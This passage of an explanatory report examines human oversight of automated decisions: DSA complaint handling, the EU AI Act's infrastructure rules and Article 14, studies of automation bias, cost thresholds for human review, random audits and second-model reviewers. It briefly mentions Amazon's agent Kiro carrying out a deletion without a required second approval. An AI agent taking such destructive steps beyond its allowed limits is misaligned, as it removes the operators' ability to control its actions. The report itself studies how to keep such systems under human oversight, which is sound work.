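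The second figure is probably too low, partly because more people will complain as the forms improve. Some complaints come from spammers and other persistent abusers, though the DSA requires platforms to warn people who often submit plainly unfounded complaints and then suspend the handling of their complaints. Even five times as many reviewers would be manageable for some of the world's richest companies.

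Outside disputes cost more per case. Platforms pay fees to the dispute body and generally can't recover them from users who lose. They can reasonably complain that a body funded by fees has an interest in attracting disputes. But their complaint would be stronger if they sent the body the disputed content more often, since a default ruling takes time and money without judging the post itself.

The best argument for letting software act first, as Facebook did with the Christchurch video, is that human review causes delay. The DSA allows software to act first and places human review after removal, so a wrongly removed post stays down while its owner waits for a decision.

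### Infrastructure under the AI Act

For infrastructure, the AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can count as a safety component in either of two ways under the Commission's draft guidelines. Its purpose may be to prevent or reduce danger to health, safety or property, as when a model detects gas leaks. Or it may have another purpose but endanger people or property if it fails. A model that adjusts water pressure to save energy could qualify in the second way if a bad setting could burst a main. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* nevertheless calls the category "a narrow gateway", because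 a system must meet several conditions at once.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding. They state that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Most of the infrastructure failures described earlier would probably fall outside these rules even if they happened in the EU after 2027. AWS's address updates and the protective devices in Spain followed instructions that people had written, and the Act does not count such systems as AI. Cloudflare's bot detector is a learned model, but the Act's introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The deletion by Amazon's agent Kiro put nobody in danger. Google's self-running cooling controller is more likely to be covered, if a failure could overheat and damage a data centre that counts as critical.

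### What Article 14 asks of the people in charge

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. In proportion to the risks, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
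- stop it in a safe state.

The organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 generally requires what Baum and Laux call a switch. It requires a gate, or approval in advance, only for some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. For those systems, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

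The law requires human oversight to suit a system's risks, degree of autonomy and setting. On a power grid, people can therefore set strict limits beforehand and watch the results instead of approving each action in advance. This partly answers the operators' objection about speed.

The duty to provide a safe stop may be harder to meet. Hundreds of stopped robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco, and switching off a controller during a grid disturbance could make the disturbance worse. Designers would need a fallback like the neutral state in Google's cooling system, with ordinary rules ready to take over. Operators also have to pay trained staff to be available whenever the system is running, which will be a greater burden for a small water company than for a national grid operator.

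None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. For AI in critical infrastructure, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. One reason was that the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance weren't ready.

The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Utilities keep equipment for decades, so this exemption could matter more than the 16-month delay. It may also discourage operators from making improvements that would bring an old system under the Act.

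### Government advice on industrial control and AI agents

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several partner countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The guidance covers machine learning models, including language models, and advises operators to consider first whether they need AI for the task. It advises those who use AI to keep people responsible for safety decisions, avoid leaving those decisions to language models, and make sure the equipment can fall back to a safe state.

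Much of this resembles Article 14, but operators can ignore it without penalty unless a regulator or a contract requires them to follow it. However, it has been available since 2025, and operators can follow it without first working out whether a system is legally a "safety component".

The agencies' 2026 guidance on AI agents is also advisory. Agents may run in an ordinary office network or cloud account rather than in the systems that control pumps or turbines, so many will fall outside the AI Act's infrastructure category, as Kiro probably would have. Only a company rule required the second approval that was missing in Kiro's case.

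## How well human reviewers catch machine errors

Human review protects people only if reviewers can recognise a machine's mistakes, and a lot of research suggests that they often can't. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) used that research to judge 41 laws, official guidelines and other documents about government algorithms. He found serious problems with each of the three approaches they take to human oversight.

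| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | A token human sign-off is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Leave the final decision to a person's discretion | 14 | People often follow bad advice and override good advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines "meaningful", and neither training nor explanations reliably cure automation bias |

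Human reviewers sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people.

Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame from the people who chose an algorithm to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to show evidence that their proposed form of human review works and to get public approval.

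Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that reviewers can't check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas a content moderator can at least watch the video. Green also cites a study of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His critique is a good reason to measure how many errors reviewers catch in a particular job, but it doesn't show that they always catch few.

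### Checking a machine's suggestions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people catch machine errors in a task with clear right answers. The researchers paid 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. In fact, the researchers had prepared the figures and planted errors in them.

| Planted error | Share caught |
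|---|---|
| Miscopied digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The errors that are hardest to catch are probably the most like those in moderation, where a reviewer has to know, for example, that a rule against graphic videos has an exception for videos that raise awareness. Trained moderators should do better than online workers who have just read the instructions. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, whereas a moderator who checks an accurate system may see one mistake in fifty, which makes it easier to stop looking.

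Beck and colleagues also required some people to supply the right figure themselves. These people corrected the AI less often, but they also made fewer unnecessary corrections. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

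An experiment closer to moderation tested how an AI should present its advice. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a short reason. Another saw arguments for and against several laws. When the AI was wrong, 46% of the first group still chose the right law, compared with 74% of the second. When the AI was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance.

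On those figures, a single suggestion gives higher average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. A platform that looks only at the average could choose the design that lets through more of the AI's mistakes. The arguments also took longer to read, with a median of just under four minutes per report, compared with about three and a half.

AI advice can also lead reviewers to see problems that aren't there. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements for mistakes in how they showed the product. When reviewers could see an AI's findings, the majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, compared with an average of 26% of the same scenes for reviewers who couldn't see them. Reviewers who saw the AI's findings about the product accepted 75% of them, though only 46% of those findings matched labels that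 people had made without seeing them. The gap between 58% and 26% is large, but five people are a small group, and some of the extra marks may be real faults that unaided reviewers had overlooked.

People sometimes trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This may be partly because participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. According to a summary of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), making people decide first reduces their reliance on wrong advice.

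The West Point study also left out errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In content moderation, this happens when software leaves up a harmful post and no reviewer opens it.

### Where assistance helped

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which Google tried PaLM 2, a language model that is now old, as an assistant to its moderators. The moderators reviewed user reports in English, about 90% of which were unfounded. The researchers ran the model silently on a random sample of 2,700 reports and found that it could have dismissed 41.5% of them while keeping 95.1% of the real violations. At those rates, in a queue of 1,000 reports with 100 violations, the model would dismiss 415 reports, including about five violations that no moderator would see.

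In a separate test, the model highlighted words in a post that might break a rule. The share of violations that moderators caught rose by 9 percentage points, and when they judged that a post broke a rule, they were right 11 percentage points more often. They took about as long as before. The moderators had volunteered, and the researchers compared their results with those from the previous two weeks, so other changes could explain part of the gain.

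Later work at Google DeepMind gives stronger evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI checked 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini model.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people deciding the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
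| The same, with people able to see the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The combination worked because people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI was weakest. Their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

The researchers tested nine versions of the assistant. People who saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence did worse on the sentences it got wrong than people with no help. People who saw only search results and quotations did better than those with no help on the sentences the AI got right, and no worse on the others. After more practice, people working alone reached 82.7% accuracy, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. A company that tests its review process only once, on new staff, could therefore keep using a tool after it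 has begun to make reviewers less accurate.

AI has also helped reviewers in a legal setting. When someone sued by a creditor never responds, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone still has to check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that an AI assistant improved reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by more than a quarter. The assistant provided citations, so reviewers could check its answers against the documents. This fits earlier research, cited in *Trusting the Tool*, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is much easier than doing the whole task.

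### What reviewers need

Reviewers need enough time, and disagreeing with the machine shouldn't take more work than agreeing. In the study by Beck and colleagues, people who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors, though they also made more needless corrections. Green suggests testing rules that require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. The greenhouse gas experiment suggests that such rules would reduce overrides, including some that would have corrected the machine's mistakes. Asking reviewers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree would at least treat both decisions alike.

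Reviewers also need information the machine didn't have, such as the nurse's request in Mark's case. They need the authority to correct the cause of a mistake, which Meta's reviewers lacked with the Colombian cartoon. Their judgement also has to be independent of the first decision, and the simplest way to ensure this is to hide the machine's verdict until they have recorded their own. This takes longer because reviewers must judge every case from the beginning, so a company might do it only for account bans and other serious decisions.

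Infrastructure operators often have the added difficulty of reviewing a machine's decisions during a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, note that stress narrows people's attention and leads to more misjudgements. They recommend practising in simulations and requiring human approval for the steps that restore service after a failure.

### When a machine should defer

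A platform can decide when to involve a reviewer by comparing expected costs. Let *p* be the chance that a post breaks a rule, *F* the cost of a wrongful removal, *R* the cost of a review, and *d* the share of the machine's wrongful removals that reviewers catch.

If the software removes the post on its own, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*)*F*. If a reviewer looks first, the platform pays *R* and still bears the cost of the mistakes that the reviewer misses, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*F*. Automatic removal is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *R* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*F*, which simplifies to:

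**p > 1 − R ÷ (dF)**

The costs in this table are invented, but the 31% is the share of definition errors that people caught in the greenhouse gas experiment.

| Decision | Cost of review | Cost of a wrongful action | Share of mistakes caught | Act automatically above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a post | $0.50 | $10 | 100% | 0.95 |
| Remove a post | $0.50 | $10 | 50% | 0.90 |
| Remove a post | $0.50 | $10 | 31% | 0.84 |
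| Ban an account | $0.50 | $500 | 100% | 0.999 |

Bans need a higher threshold than post removals because a person who is wrongly banned can lose years of messages or a business, rather than the single post usually lost to a wrongful removal. At a threshold of 0.999, software may ban an account without human review only if at most one such ban in 1,000 would be wrong. Properly reviewing an account takes longer than reviewing a post. If that review costs $5, the threshold falls to 0.99, which is still much stricter than the threshold for removing a post.

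When reviewers catch fewer errors, the threshold for automatic removal falls, because their reviews are less worth paying for. But the expected harm from mistakes is higher at a lower threshold. It is $1.60 per post at 0.84, compared with $0.50 at 0.95. Training the reviewers may be better than doing without them.

Leaving the post up is another option. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) recommends deciding whether to send a post to a reviewer based on the smaller of two expected losses, one from acting wrongly and one from missing a violation. If a missed violation costs $50 and reviewers make no mistakes, a 50-cent review is worth paying for on any post with between a 1% and a 95% chance of breaking the rule. That range covers a huge number of posts, so a platform would have to decide which to review first.

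The formula also assumes that a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of a violation. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators and found all of them overconfident. Rescaling their scores reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy to about a third to a sixth of its original size, without changing any decision. The models were small and freely available, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones. Half of the test items were harmful, but very few items on a real platform are, so a company would need to rescale the scores on its own traffic.

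Someone also has to choose *F*. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) sets it from the business a moderation company would lose when customers left over undetected errors, which makes a mistake cost only about one and a half times as much as a review. A user who lost an account would surely put the cost higher. The paper's system also usefully records why a case is doubtful, so it can send a post with missing context to a senior reviewer and prompt a rewrite of the rules when they have a gap.

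Delay lowers the threshold for automatic removal, because a harmful post can spread while it waits for review. If waiting costs $5 for each harmful post, reviewers are perfect, and the other costs stay the same, the threshold drops from 0.95 to about 0.63. This supports fast automatic removal of something like the Christchurch video, but not of an old comment with three views, which is unlikely to spread during review.

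Review also slows down when reviewers are overloaded, as Waymo's were in the blackout. In *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), the software picks the next post for review each time a reviewer becomes free. Classifiers seem fairly good at ranking posts for review. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that full automation would remove many harmless posts or miss a lot of hate speech in every language tested, but that the same models could direct reviewers to the posts most likely to break the rules. In its simulation, roughly 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to hateful posts in German. At least ten times as many were needed for Arabic, partly because the models were worse at detecting hate speech in that language.

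### Random audits

Human reviewers see posts that the system defers because their scores are doubtful, and posts whose owners appeal. Neither process catches a mistake that the model made with high confidence and nobody appealed. Such a mistake may also persist, because models are often trained on the posts that people review. A random audit can find these mistakes because it is equally likely to select any decision, regardless of its score or whether the user complained.

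The number of decisions to check depends on the error rate *e* and the margin of error *m*:

**sample size = 1.96² × e(1 − e) ÷ m²**

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Estimating a 1% error rate to within 0.2 percentage points requires reviewing about 9,500 decisions, almost regardless of the platform's size. One reviewer checking 200 a day would finish in about 48 working days. Separate estimates for all 24 official EU languages would require 228,000 decisions, or about a year's work for five reviewers, which a large platform can easily afford.

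A sample of that size would contain about 95 mistakes. If 40 of them involved the same rule or the same kind of picture, engineers could look for the cause and for other people it had affected.

But a single sample of all decisions gives little information about rare ones. If one action in 1,000 is a ban, the 9,500 decisions would include only nine or ten bans, so a platform should sample bans separately. A strict limit on wrong bans is especially hard to verify, because auditors would have to check about 3,000 bans and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was wrong. Posts left up also need their own sample, with extra posts from the middle of the score range, because an ordinary random sample would contain hardly any violations.

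Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly disagreed with 1% of correct decisions, a true error rate of 1% would look like about 2%. Two people could judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The reviewers shouldn't see the machine's decision first, or the audit would partly measure their trust in the machine.

### A second model as the reviewer

A platform might reasonably ask why it should pay people to check a machine's work if they miss many of its errors anyway. A second model doesn't get tired, costs far less than a person, and can be more accurate, as the AI was in the tests by Jain and colleagues. Meta also claims that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people.

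A reviewer has to be right in the cases the first model got wrong, and high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared decision models, which return only probabilities, with ordinary language models. Companies use both to grade essays, chatbot replies and other text. On the most confident errors of a decision model called Jev, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if the models had erred independently. More expensive language models repeated the errors too.

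Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model. The researchers tested grading rather than moderation, and some of the "errors" may reflect the human graders' unwritten conventions. Even so, the result gives strong reason to doubt that a second model provides an independent check.

Suppose a classifier confidently makes 1,000 wrongful removals. A second model that repeated 96% of those mistakes would catch 40. A person who caught 31% would catch 310, despite being less accurate overall. These rates come from different tasks, so the comparison only illustrates how much shared errors could matter.

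*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that extra AI judges also help less than one would expect from their number. Kim and colleagues found that models built on the same architecture make more similar mistakes, so a platform should at least avoid using a judge closely related to the first model.

People can make the same errors as a machine, but disagreement between a person and a model is still useful. Thomas and colleagues suggest having both judge the same post and sending it to more people if they differ. Their model disagreed with 7.4% of 80,000 human decisions. They reviewed 400 of these disagreements and, depending on the policy, sided with the model in 34–49% of cases and with the original moderator in 43–52%.

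A platform could measure the value of a human reviewer and a second model by mixing known mistakes into the work and counting how many each catches. A model that is a poor replacement for the reviewer may still be worth using as an extra check. With *F* at $10, a model that caught only 4% of wrongful removals but cost one cent per check would be worth running on posts with scores up to 0.975, which is above the point where a 50-cent human review starts to cost more than it saves.
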